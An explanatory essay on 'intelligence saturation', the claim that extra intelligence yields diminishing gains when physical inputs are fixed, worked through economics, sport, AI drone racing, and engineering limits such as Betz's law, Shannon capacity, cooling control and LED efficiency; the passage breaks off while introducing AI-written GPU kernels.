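# Intelligence saturation: why returns to added intelligence diminish when physical inputs are fixed

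## What the claim says

Intelligence saturation is the claim that extra intelligence helps a task less and less, and eventually hardly at all, when the physical means of doing it stay the same. Those means may be manual labor, machines, materials, energy, experiments or waiting time. Neuroscientist Konrad Kording and labor economist Ioana Marinescu, both at the University of Pennsylvania, named the idea in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They wanted to know how far artificial intelligence could raise output and wages if it kept growing much faster than the rest of the economy.

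Kording explained the idea to Penn Today, the university's news service, using the example of restacking a pile of books on a table. A more intelligent person would probably finish sooner by planning the order and making fewer useless moves. But hands need some minimum time to lift and set down that many books, however good the plan.

The example becomes simple arithmetic if the time splits into two parts:

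task time = physical minimum + avoidable waste

Suppose the minimum is 300 seconds, an ordinary worker wastes another 300, and each addition of intelligence removes half of whatever waste remains.

| Halvings of the waste | Waste (seconds) | Task time (seconds) | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 600 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 150 | 450 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 75 | 375 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 337.5 | 10.7 |
| No limit | 0 | 300 | 12.0 |

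The first halving saves 150 seconds and the third saves 37.5. A perfect planner still needs 300 seconds, so speed can at most double.

The maximum gain depends on how much of the original time was waste. If only 60 of the 600 seconds were physically necessary, the maximum gain would be tenfold. The claim therefore does not imply that the remaining gains are small, and determining their size requires measuring the task.

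The steady shrinking of the gains also depends on the assumption that each step removes half the waste. If each step instead removed a flat 50 seconds, hourly output would rise from 6 to 6.5, 7.2, 8, 9, 10.3 and 12, with each step adding more than the one before, and then stop rising. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the shape of the approach to the ceiling depends partly on how one counts steps, but the ceiling is 12 in both cases.

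### The economic terms

Economists describe a task like this with a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of the inputs. Here one input is intelligence, and the others are physical inputs, meaning anything the task needs other than information processing. Kording and Marinescu borrow the word "effector" from robotics and the study of movement. It means the part of a person or machine that changes the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence directs the effectors, and more intelligence makes them less wasteful.

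Workers and machines can each supply both kinds of input, so this division differs from the usual one between them. It also differs from the split between manual and mental work. Kording and Marinescu class surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching as physical because somebody has to be there in person, although all three take a great deal of thought.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs unchanged. A textbook chapter, the University of Hawaii's *6.2 Production in the Short Run*, illustrates it with lumberjacks who share one two-person saw. One lumberjack fells 4 trees, two fell 10, three fell 12, four fell 13, and five still fell 13, so the marginal products are 4, 6, 2, 1 and 0. The second worker adds more than the first because the saw is built for two, so returns can rise before they fall. The third and fourth can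 oil the blade or fetch water, and the fifth has nothing useful to do. The saw has become a bottleneck, which economists also call a weak link, meaning an input that limits total output because the other inputs cannot make up for it.

Whether a bottleneck forms depends on how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Only complements produce a ceiling on output. At a σ of exactly 1, each addition of intelligence yields less than the last, and the gain shrinks towards zero, but total output still grows without limit. Diminishing returns alone are therefore a weaker claim than saturation. Kording and Marinescu write in their conclusion that marginal returns to intelligence "tend to zero", which can be true with or without a limit on output, but they argue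 for saturation, in which output converges on a finite limit.

### From farmland to AI

The reasoning began with farming. Econlib, an online economics library, credits the eighteenth-century French minister Turgot as the first economist to recognize that successive additions of an input to agriculture yield less and less. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill stated the law of diminishing returns plainly, writing that on a given piece of land "doubling the labour does not double the produce". He compared the limit to an elastic band rather than a wall, because a farmer feels its pull long before the band is fully stretched.

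Mill said the law of diminishing returns holds only for a given state of agricultural skill and knowledge. Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), made the same exception for any "improvement in the arts of agriculture". Both men therefore held fixed the input that AI would add. They saw knowledge as the force that worked against diminishing returns, and Mill's examples included crop rotation, new fertilizers and tile drainage. Marshall remarked that David Ricardo, an earlier theorist of the law, could not have anticipated the inventions that later revolutionized English farming.

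So the law of diminishing returns in agriculture does not establish the claim about intelligence. Kording and Marinescu keep the law's logic but replace land with bodies and machines, and labor with intelligence. Whether the logic still holds depends on what the added intelligence does. A farmer who learns to hoe at the right moment gets more out of the existing field, and there must be some limit to that gain, but one who works out how to drain a marsh changes the field itself. Marshall thought that, however the arts of agriculture developed, each addition of capital and labor to the same land must eventually yield less extra produce, but he did not say the same of additions to knowledge.

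In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that economists study the "marginal returns to intelligence", as they already did for labor, land and capital, and look for the other factors that become limiting when intelligence is very high. He gave the example of an air force, where hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. By 2026 he was making a similar point with Amdahl's law, a principle of computer science under which the slowest component limits the speed of a system. Fortune (2026) explained the law's implication that if AI automates most of a job, the part left to humans sets the pace.

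In his essay, Amodei rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He expected physical and social limits to constrain AI heavily at first, then less as intelligence found ways around them.

Kording and Marinescu named the claim in November 2025 and formalized it using a standard production function, then used this model to simulate wages. They hold physical inputs constant and ask at what level output stops growing, whereas Amodei was at least as interested in how long those inputs would stay constant. The two positions are compatible, but a reader who takes only one will picture the next twenty years very differently depending on which it is.

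### Better, faster, or more of it

"More intelligence" can mean better decisions, faster decisions, or more copies of a mind deciding at once. For the person with the books, a better decision might be to carry six volumes at a time, and faster decisions would shorten the pauses between moves. Extra copies would add almost nothing, because one person can follow only one set of instructions at a time. They would help much more in a warehouse where a hundred workers stood idle because nobody was directing them.

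Of the three, only better decisions can reduce the number of moves, so the physical minimum is harder to find than the example suggests. The 300 seconds has to be the time under the best plan anyone could devise for those hands. If an observer times a merely competent worker instead, the figure will be too high, which will make the ceiling look lower than it is.

Discussions of AI often combine the three senses. Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed, in millions of copies. Kording and Marinescu use a single quantity, AI capital, which is the stock of effective computing power (hardware adjusted for how much of it is in use and how efficient its software is). An owner of AI capital could use it for any of the three. The evidence usually concerns only one. Studies of whether people with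 high IQs earn more are relevant to better decisions, while studies of what happens when a field hires more researchers come closer to testing extra copies. Kording and Marinescu cite both in support of saturation, but a low return to one kind of intelligence is only weak evidence about the return to another.

### Two claims it resembles

The saturation claim is compatible with rapid AI progress, though people sometimes hear it as a forecast that progress is about to slow. In his blog post *Intelligence saturation*, Kording grants that AI is scaling at "unbelievable rates", with the price of language-model output halving roughly every six months. Amodei likewise expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly while other factors come to limit its effect.

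Mathematics shows how the two questions differ. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) recounts that three years after OpenAI described its models as good at grade-school math, the company announced that they had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. A proof needs almost nothing physical beyond the computers that find it, so the saturation claim gives no reason to expect an early ceiling there. The claim would apply to someone trying to use the mathematics to build a better aircraft with the same wind tunnel and factory.

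The claim also differs from the view that intelligence itself has a maximum. In the book example, the planner's intelligence can increase forever, and only its usefulness for that pile of books levels off. A maximum on intelligence would be a separate, additional limit. The best plan the planner could find might then take 350 seconds, even though the hands could finish in 300.

### The conditions it rests on

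Everything so far assumes that the quantity of physical inputs is fixed. Textbooks call a period in which at least one input cannot change the short run, and a period in which all of them can the long run. A pizzeria, for example, may be unable to move to a bigger building until its lease expires. For AI, the practical question is how long physical inputs stay fixed. In an op-ed, *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Kording and Marinescu cite an average of 25.6 months to complete manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million. Physical inputs therefore change slowly compared with software, but they do change. When they grow, the limit on output rises. A second worker who can restack books without getting in the first one's way raises the limit from 12 tasks an hour to 24.

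The claim also requires the design of the physical inputs to stay fixed, and this condition has drawn the sharpest objections. A clever enough person would stop restacking by hand and build a trolley. One reader of the op-ed complained that the argument seems to ignore the possibility that AI could design robots, and the factories to make them, and so multiply its influence on the physical world. Marshall gave an older example of people improving a physical input. He compared a soil to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, then described land in the Channel Islands that lacked phosphoric acid and potash. Growers spread seaweed from the beaches on it and raised £100 worth of early potatoes from a single acre. Kording and Marinescu do not dispute that intelligence can improve physical technology, but their model leaves the process out, and they list it as a subject for future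 research.

Finally, intelligence and physical inputs must be complements. If customers will accept a chatbot in place of a call center, or a video in place of a class, then intelligence replaces the physical input and can keep doing so as it grows. Kording doubts that this holds for the economy as a whole. "Until we move into cyberspace," he told Penn Today, "we kind of need actual stuff." That is a sensible presumption, but he says on his blog that nobody is measuring σ for intelligence and physical output. The baseline in the Brookings paper sets σ at 0.6, a figure that other economists estimated for capital and labor in American manufacturing.

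## Sport and racing with a fixed body

Sport allows a narrower test of saturation than a whole economy does, because an athlete's body barely changes during a contest and someone always times the performance. Kording uses the example of a baseball batter. He argues that even an infinitely smarter brain would not reach every pitch, because some balls are too far away or too fast and muscles contract at fixed rates. He gives no times, but typical figures show how little time a batter has.

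A fastball that leaves the pitcher's hand at 95 miles an hour (153 km/h) takes roughly 400 milliseconds to reach the plate, about 17 meters away. The swing takes about 150 milliseconds, and a person needs about 200 milliseconds to start moving after seeing something unexpected. That leaves the batter about 50 milliseconds to watch the ball, which travels about two meters in that time.

Good hitters cope by predicting. They read the pitcher's arm before he releases the ball, know what he likes to throw, and begin to move before they have decided to swing. A hitter who predicted perfectly would know at release where and when the ball would arrive, so he would never chase a bad pitch and would start every swing on time. Even the best major-league hitters fail to get a hit in about two-thirds of their at-bats, so hitters still have a lot to gain from better prediction.

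It can do much less about how hard the ball comes off the bat. For a wooden bat that meets the ball squarely, a standard approximation is:

exit speed = 0.2 × pitch speed + 1.2 × bat speed

If a pitch has slowed to 87 miles an hour by the time it reaches the plate and the bat is moving at 70, the ball leaves at about 101. A batter who predicted every pitch perfectly but had the same swing would reach 101 far more often, but would not get 110 from that pitch. Because he wouldn't have to wait to read the pitch, he might have time for a longer, harder swing that added a few miles an hour, but any further gain would require stronger or faster muscles.

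### Why the best plan still misses

The analogy comes out of Kording's research on movement. Körding (as he then spelled his name) and Daniel Wolpert, in *Bayesian Integration in Sensorimotor Learning* (2004), asked people to reach for a target without seeing their hand. A cursor stood in for the hand, but the computer shifted it sideways by an amount that varied from trial to trial, averaging 1 centimeter with a standard deviation of 0.5. On most trials people glimpsed the cursor once, halfway through the reach, and sometimes it was blurred. With practice they learned to trust the glimpse when it was sharp and to fall back on the average shift when it was not, much as Bayes's rule prescribes:

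estimate = w × what the eye reports + (1 − w) × the average from experience

Here w is the variance of the shifts divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the eye's errors. If the eye's typical error is also 0.5 centimeters, w is one half and the combined estimate is off by about 0.35 centimeters. This is more accurate than either source alone, but no cleverer use of the same glimpse and experience could reduce the error further. That would take a sharper or longer look. Eyes and viewing time are physical inputs too, and they limit a batter's predictions to well below the accuracy of the perfect predictor above.

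Muscles add error even when the estimate is right. Christopher Harris and Wolpert, in *Signal-Dependent Noise Determines Motor Planning* (1998), proposed that the random noise in commands to muscles grows in proportion to their size. They calculated which movements would scatter least around their target under this noise, and the results matched the smooth way people move their eyes and arms.

The proposal explains why faster movements are less accurate. Moving an arm the same distance in half the time takes four times the force, which produces four times the noise. But the noise has less time to push the hand off course, so in a simple model of a mass driven by a noisy force, the final error rises by about 40 percent. A batter who is 10 milliseconds early or late can send the ball foul. A batter with the best possible brain would choose the best compromise between a hard swing and an accurate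 one, but would still miss sometimes.

In sprinting, planning matters even less. In *Faster Top Running Speeds Are Achieved with Greater Ground Forces Not More Rapid Leg Movements* (2000), Peter Weyand and colleagues measured 33 runners on a treadmill. At top speed, the fast runners pushed harder on the ground than the slow ones but took about the same time to swing a leg forward.

Over a full step, a runner's push on the ground has to average out to body weight, or the runner would rise or sink. Suppose the body travels one meter while a foot is down and the leg needs 0.36 seconds to swing forward. At 10 meters a second, the foot is down for 0.10 seconds and each airborne phase lasts 0.13, so the push during contact must average 2.3 times body weight. At 12 meters a second, the foot is down for 0.083 seconds and the push must average 2.7 times body weight. A cleverer runner might start better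 and waste less motion, but would still need legs that can push that hard in that little time.

### The same drone with a different pilot

Drone racing comes close to changing an athlete's brain while keeping the same body, because a person and a computer can fly identical aircraft. Human pilots steer the drone through a series of gates by remote control, wearing goggles that show the view from its camera.

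Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, raced an AI system called Swift against three human champions. Swift was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and each race was three laps of a 75-meter course with seven gates. The humans had a week to practice. Swift won 15 of the 25 races. Its best race took 17.465 seconds, about half a second (2.7 percent) less than the best human race of 17.956 seconds. Swift's median lap was 5.52 seconds, while the three humans' medians ranged from 5.76 to 6.80.

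Part of that lead came from quicker reactions. Swift needed 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, against an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier on average. The earlier start alone accounts for about a quarter of the half-second. Swift also had motion sensors, whereas the humans could not feel the drone accelerate. The humans had the better camera, with four times as many frames a second. So the test held the drone fixed but changed the pilot's senses and reflexes as well as judgment.

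Better judgment probably did contribute. In the split-S, a half-loop down through two stacked gates, the human pilots were faster than Swift at the beginning and end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift plans further ahead, since human pilots look only about one gate ahead.

Whether 2.7 percent is a lot depends on how close both pilots were to the drone's limit. In *Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight*, Foehn, Romero and Scaramuzza (2021) had calculated such limits for a similar seven-gate course. Their program ran for about 40 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, searching for the rotor thrusts that would take a drone through all the gates in the least time. That minimum time depends on the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio, which is its maximum upward push divided by its weight.

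| Thrust-to-weight ratio | Calculated minimum lap (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 7.14 |
| 3.15 | 6.27 |
| 3.3 | 6.10 |
| 3.6 | 5.81 |

Two professional pilots flew best laps of 6.39 and 6.45 seconds. The computer, following the plan for a ratio of 3.3, took 6.05 seconds. The real drone had a ratio of about 4, so its true minimum lap time was below 5.81 seconds, and a perfect pilot could have cut at least 9 percent from the best human lap. An earlier paper on the same method, *CPC* (2020), found a similar margin for a single maneuver, which a human flew in 0.984 seconds against a calculated minimum of 0.874.

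These ceilings are low compared with the book-stacking example, where perfect planning doubled the speed. Adding thrust saves more time than improving the pilot. Raising the thrust-to-weight ratio from 2.5 to 3.6 cuts the calculated lap time by 19 percent, while replacing the best human pilot with the computer cut the real lap time by 5 percent. Thrust also has diminishing returns, since each increase in the table saves less time per unit than the one before.

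### A better plan or a better goal

The calculated minimum time is hard to reach because a drone at full thrust has no spare power to correct its course when a gust or a weak battery takes it off the planned path. Foehn and colleagues therefore planned for less thrust than the drone had.

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) showed how much this matters in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, which compared three controllers. Trajectory tracking calculates the fastest path and schedule in advance and tries to follow both. Contouring control follows a planned path but adjusts its timing. The third controller used reinforcement learning with no planned path, and earned rewards mainly for getting closer to the next gate. The table gives the average lap time, with the share of successful flights in brackets.

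| Controller | Simple simulation | Realistic simulation | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory tracking | 4.92 s (44%) | no successes | no successes |
| Contouring control | 5.03 s (76%) | 5.34 s (20%) | 5.54 s (50%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.14 s (100%) | 5.26 s (100%) | 5.35 s (85%) |

The controller with the best plan for the simplified drone crashed the real one immediately. Song and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning was simply better at optimizing. When they had it track a trajectory, it followed the path less accurately than the conventional method did. Its advantage came from pursuing a better objective, progress through the gates, which is close to what a racer wants. A drone with that objective can find a new way through when it drifts off line, instead of returning to an outdated plan.

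This complicates the idea of adding "more intelligence". Computing a more exact path would have gained nothing, because the path was already exact for a simplified model that didn't match the real drone. Lap times would have stopped improving with more planning effort, even though posing the problem differently could still reduce them considerably. The learned controller averaged 5.35 seconds on the real drone, about 9 percent slower than the simplified model's 4.92 seconds, but Song and colleagues say the true minimum for the physical drone is unknown, so it is uncertain how much more time could be saved.

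### Racing on someone else's track

Both Zurich systems raced in the researchers' own arena, as DeGeurin (2026) points out in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* when comparing Swift with a later winner from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). In April 2025, the Delft system won the AI time trial at a competition in Abu Dhabi, then beat three human world champions in a knockout. According to TU Delft, the organizers designed both the drone and the track.

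*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Its fastest run in the knockout took 16.59 seconds for two laps of eleven gates, while the best recorded time for Killian, one of the champions it beat, was 19.71 seconds. That gap is far wider than Swift's, but it probably exaggerates the difference in skill, because a pilot in a knockout only has to beat one opponent. None of the three humans posted a time in the heat against Delft, and neither side posted one in the final.

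The contest between AI teams is more informative because they all flew the organizers' drone. Delft's reached about 100 km/h. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another team's entry, which reached 43.2 km/h in the time trial and still finished on the podium in several categories. Better software can therefore more than double the speed of the same machine when it is flying far below its physical limit.

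Software also made up for poor hardware. In hard turns the drone's accelerometer hit its maximum reading of 16 g and gave wildly wrong values, which caused crashes. Bahnam and colleagues programmed the computer to detect this and use a prediction from a model of the drone instead. One of their fast controllers completed two of four flights without the fix and three of three with it. The samples are tiny, but here intelligence replaced a better sensor, a physical input that the rules did not allow the team to fit.

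The gap between the leading AI teams has since narrowed. Fortune (2019) reported that Delft's winning program was 25 percent faster than the runner-up in a 2019 race between identical drones. Bernama reported that the two fastest laps at the second Abu Dhabi championship, in January 2026, were 12.032 and 12.832 seconds, a difference of about 6 percent. One of the organizers told DroneLife that software accounted for almost all the progress since the first season. The gap would be expected to shrink as teams near a common limit, but it may also have shrunk because they copied each other's methods.

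Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the 75-meter course with identical drones that had a thrust-to-weight ratio of 6.5. From a standing start, the AI finished three laps in 16.065 seconds and the Swiss champion Marvin Schaepper in 17.109. Nearly all of that gap came from the first lap, which Schaepper began from a podium and the AI from a hover. With the same drone and both at speed, the AI was only slightly faster, with a best lap of 5.10 seconds to Schaepper's 5.19, even though a motion-capture system gave it the exact position of everything.

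Added intelligence could still improve other measures of performance. Geles and colleagues trained one kind of drone controller to fly alone and another against a varied pool of opponents. In simulated four-drone races, the solo-trained controllers averaged 4.93 seconds a lap and the others 4.96. But when each kind was tested in groups of up to eight drones, the solo-trained controllers crashed 78 percent of the time and the others 23 percent. Survival in traffic still had room to improve when lap time had nearly saturated, so a ceiling on one measure is weak evidence of a ceiling on others.

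Full-size driverless cars are at an earlier stage. *Triumph in Abu Dhabi*, from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), gives a best lap of 57.57 seconds for the former Formula 1 driver Daniil Kvyat and 59.1 seconds for the university's driverless car. In September 2026, Maher's *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* still put such cars a few seconds behind human drivers.

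### New techniques, bodies and equipment

The high jump shows how badly people can misjudge the limits of performance. Until the late 1960s most elite jumpers used the straddle, rolling over the bar face down. Dick Fosbury went over backward, head first, and won the 1968 Olympics with 2.24 meters. A jumper's takeoff determines how high the body's center of mass will rise. In the Fosbury flop the body arches over the bar one part at a time, so the center of mass can pass beneath it, and the jumper can clear a higher bar with the same takeoff.

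Fosbury showed that the maximum height a given body could clear had always been higher than the best straddle jumpers' results suggested. Those jumpers were as poor a guide to the limit as a merely competent worker is in the book example. The drone calculations are a safer guide because the program searched over thrusts instead of copying a pilot, but they still depend on the model of the drone.

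The flop's advantage over the straddle was also smaller than its fame suggests. Vladimir Yashchenko set a world record of 2.34 meters with the straddle in 1978, ten years after Fosbury's win. Javier Sotomayor's 2.45 meters, set with the flop in 1993, was still the record three decades later. The new idea led to another period of improvement, and then progress stalled again. It also depended on foam landing mats, which had only recently become common when Fosbury won, because few jumpers would risk landing on their neck in a sandpit.

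Training changes the body, so intelligence applied to training can increase the physical input, but only as fast as the body adapts. A coach who understands how sprinters produce force can design better exercises, but the muscle still takes months to grow.

New equipment can improve results much faster. Don Bragg set a pole vault record of 4.80 meters with a metal pole in 1960. By August 1963 John Pennel had cleared 5.20 meters with a fiberglass pole, which bends and returns energy to the vaulter. This 8 percent gain in three years came from a change that the vaulter's brain and body could not have made alone. Engineers who redesign whole machines have far more freedom than sports officials allow athletes.

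### When a small lead decides everything

Performance can level off while the reward for being slightly better does not. Suppose two racers' times vary at random from race to race, by the same amount and in a bell-shaped pattern, and one is faster on average. The chance that the faster one wins is:

P(win) = Φ(average lead ÷ (√2 × standard deviation of each racer's times))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a probability. With an average lead of 0.1 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, the faster racer wins 56 percent of the time. If both racers become more consistent and the standard deviation falls to 0.05 seconds, the faster racer wins 92 percent of the time with the same lead. If the lead and the standard deviation shrink in proportion, the odds don't change.

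So the value of a last bit of skill depends on how large it is relative to the role of chance. The January 2026 championship ended with a best-of-nine match between the human champion Minchan Kim and an AI drone. DroneDJ reported that the match was tied at four wins each when the drone clipped a gate in the deciding race. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes Kim waiting for the machine to make a mistake. With a slightly more reliable controller, the drone might have won.

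How a contest is scored also affects which skills are worth developing. Geles and colleagues found that their solo-trained controllers took the most first places despite their many crashes, so a team that cared only about winning might prefer them. The safer controllers do better under scoring that rewards finishing.

*The Economics of Superstars* (Sherwin Rosen, 1981) explained how small differences in talent can become large differences in income when one performer can serve a huge market. Racing for a prize has a similar effect, but a race has only one winner, however good the field becomes. A team may therefore keep paying for better pilots or software long after lap times have stopped falling, and its rivals lose most of what it gains. So heavy spending on intelligence in a competitive field is poor evidence that intelligence is still adding much to total output.

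## Machines near and far from their physical limits

Engineers can often calculate the best a machine could possibly do, and so how much is left for intelligence to gain. The measure is a headroom ratio:

headroom = best possible performance ÷ present performance

For a quantity to be reduced, such as time or energy, headroom is instead the present amount divided by the lowest possible amount. The pile of books took 600 seconds and needed at least 300, so its headroom was 2. The best human drone lap had a headroom of at least 1.1. Even perfect intelligence could save at most a sixth of the time or energy when the headroom is 1.2, but up to nine-tenths when it is 10.

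The best possible performance depends on what an engineer may change. The operating limit is the best anyone could do with the existing machine. The design limit is the best that any machine of the same kind could do, and the physical limit is the best that the laws of nature allow for the job.

Suppose an electric kettle uses 0.11 kilowatt-hours to boil a liter of water from 20°C. The most its controls can do is switch it off the moment the water boils, which might save a little. Any kettle that turns electricity into heat needs at least 0.093 kilowatt-hours, so the design has a headroom of about 1.2. But a heat pump draws heat from the surrounding air instead of making it, and an ideal one could boil the same liter with about 0.011 kilowatt-hours. Against that physical limit, the headroom is 10. Nobody sells such a kettle, which would be slow and expensive, but an efficient kettle is not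 necessarily close to the physical limit. Intelligence can therefore saturate at the limit of one kind of design while the physical limit is still far away.

### Wind turbines and radio codes

A wind turbine cannot take all the energy out of the wind, because the air has to keep moving to make way for more. If the air leaves at a fraction *a* of its original speed, and passes the rotor at the average of the two speeds, the share of energy captured is:

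share captured = ½ × (1 + a) × (1 − a²)

A wind turbine can capture at most 16/27, or 59.3 percent, of the wind's kinetic energy, which happens when the air leaves at one-third of its original speed. Slowing the wind to half its speed captures 56 percent, and slowing it to a fifth captures 58 percent. Modern large turbines peak at 45 to 50 percent, according to Wikipedia's *Betz's law*, so reaching the limit would multiply their peak output by 1.2 to 1.3.

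This is a physical limit for an open rotor with a given wind and swept area, so those are the quantities worth changing. Making the blades 10 percent longer increases the area they sweep by 21 percent, which adds slightly more power than perfecting the aerodynamics of the best turbine. In strong winds even that gain disappears, because the generator reaches its maximum power and the turbine turns its blades to catch less wind.

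Error-correcting codes have come even closer to their limit. These codes add redundant bits to a message so that a receiver can repair errors caused by noise. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a noisy channel has a maximum rate for reliable communication:

maximum rate = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

A channel 20 megahertz wide, with a signal 100 times stronger than the noise, can carry at most 133 megabits a second, no matter how good the code is. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues simulated a code that came within 0.04 decibels of the Shannon limit, so it needed about 1 percent more power than the theoretical minimum. It worked on blocks of ten million bits, which are too long for a phone call, and practical codes fall somewhat further short of the limit.

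This may be the clearest case of intelligence saturation in engineering, since a code is almost entirely a product of thought and its physical inputs are easy to list. But phone networks kept getting faster by using more bandwidth, more antennas and more closely spaced masts.

### Better control of the same cooling equipment

Cooling is further from its limits, and engineers have tested how much better control can save without new equipment. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on past records from a large Chinese data center. It then ran the air-cooling units in two server rooms, where it could change only each unit's fan speed and how far its cold-water valve opened. Over more than 2,000 hours of operation, it cut the ratio of the units' energy use to the servers' by 14 to 21 percent compared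 with conventional controls.

Much of the opportunity arises because a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed. One fan at full speed and another at half speed together use 1.125 times the power of a single fan at full speed. Running both at three-quarters speed moves the same amount of air but lowers that figure to 0.84, a saving of 25 percent. Spreading the work this way requires one controller that monitors the whole room, rather than a separate controller for each unit. The learned controller generally ran the fans slower and opened the valves slightly wider.

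The saving was small in absolute terms. The best result cut the energy used by the units in one room from about 4.4 kilowatt-hours to 3.4 for every 100 the servers used. The comparison also leaves out the chillers that supply the cold water, which may have used slightly more energy. Because Zhan and colleagues did not calculate the operating limit, it is unclear whether the controller achieved most of the possible saving or only the easy part.

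Other trials have found savings of a similar size. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by a team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, reports about 9 and 13 percent at two sites. Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024), in *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?*, put the expected saving in commercial buildings at 15 to 25 percent, based on 56 field tests. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.)

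*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two different controllers on the same heat pump in an occupied house, for a month each. One saved 18.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9) and the other 20.9 percent (2.6 to 38.3). These measurements are too weak to show that the similar savings reflect a common ceiling. The second controller also kept the house cooler and drew three complaints, so some of its saving came from delivering less heat.

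Tests that cover only part of a building can mislead much more. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated five cold days in a building where a clever controller ran one of the two zones. That zone's heating bill fell by 18 percent, from $10.17 to $8.34. But heat leaked into it from the other zone, whose bill rose by $1.21, and the building as a whole saved 1.5 percent. Of the 80 field studies in a review they cite, 46 controlled less than a whole building, and none of the 46 explicitly allowed for this leakage. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts critics' objections that Google's well-known report of a 40 percent cut in cooling energy in 2016 lacked peer review and that others could not reproduce it.

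Once someone has found an improvement, it sometimes takes very little intelligence to get most of the gain. Henze and colleagues describe an office building in California where an advanced controller cut the energy use of rooftop units by about 40 percent. The building's engineers then wrote simple schedules that imitated the controller and kept much of the saving.

Finding it can be expensive, though. The team behind that controller reported that advanced control of two floors of an office building took ten person-months of engineering. Many buildings probably waste energy because an expert's time costs more than the wasted energy. Cheap AI could help those buildings a lot even if it controlled them no better than a good engineer.

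Changing the equipment can save far more. *Hitachi Vantara deploys low-power cooling in Netherlands* (Salivio, 2026) describes a data center cooling system that uses a phase change material, which absorbs heat as it melts. The system removes 240 kilowatts of heat using 5 to 8 kilowatts of electricity, while a conventional refrigeration system would use an estimated 60 to 80. If that estimate is accurate, the new design uses about 90 percent less electricity.

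The physical limit explains how such a large saving is possible. With temperatures in kelvin, pumping heat from a room to warmer air outside takes at least:

minimum power = heat removed × (outside temperature − room temperature) ÷ room temperature

Removing 240 kilowatts of heat from a room at 25°C when the outside air is at 35°C takes at least about 8 kilowatts of power. When the outside air is cooler than the room, heat can flow out unaided and the minimum is zero. Dutch air is cooler than 25°C for most of the year, so a conventional refrigerator uses most of its electricity to move heat that could flow out unaided. No controller could have saved that electricity while the refrigerator had to do the cooling.

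### From filaments to LEDs

Lighting has already gone through this kind of change. Engineers rate lamps in lumens per watt, where a lumen is a unit of light weighted by the sensitivity of the human eye. A filament shines because it is hot, and most of its radiation is invisible infrared. Hotter filaments produce more visible light per watt, but tungsten melts at about 3,400°C, where it would give about 52 lumens per watt. Ordinary bulbs ran cooler to last longer, and gave about 13 lumens per watt.

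In a light-emitting diode (LED), electrons give off light as they lose energy inside a semiconductor, so no part has to be heated until it glows. According to *R&D Challenges*, an archived account of LED research, white LEDs were at first no more efficient than filament bulbs. By 2010, an LED replacement lamp with similarly warm light gave about 62 lumens per watt, more than a filament could give even at its melting point.

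The U.S. Department of Energy's *2018 Solid-State Lighting* (2019) gives a practical limit of 255 lumens per watt for LEDs that use a phosphor, a coating that converts some of their light to other colors. It gives a theoretical limit of 325 lumens per watt for LEDs that emit every color directly.

| Lamp | Lumens per watt | Design limit | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filament bulb | 13 | 52 | 4 |
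| First white LEDs | about 13 | 255 | about 20 |
| Warm white LED lamp, 2010 | 62 | 255 | 4.1 |
| Best household LED bulbs today | about 210 | 255 | 1.2 |

When white LEDs first appeared, they performed no better than existing lamps, but they had more room to improve. Phosphor LEDs are now near their limit, and a large further gain would need LEDs that emit all their light directly, without a phosphor, or a change in what people want from a lamp. Pure green light can reach 683 lumens per watt, for example, but few people would want to light their homes with it.

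The ratio between a machine's efficiency and its physical limit is a poor guide to how quickly the machine will approach that limit. *R&D Challenges* projected that the lighting industry would reach its efficiency limit by about 2020, but the best household bulbs are still short of it.

### AI-written programs for a fixed chip

AI can now do this sort of engineering on a large scale. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which more than a thousand AI agents at a time wrote programs called kernels for Nvidia's B200 chip. Each kernel carries out one operation in an AI model, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The chip and the operation stayed the same, so the operating limit applied.

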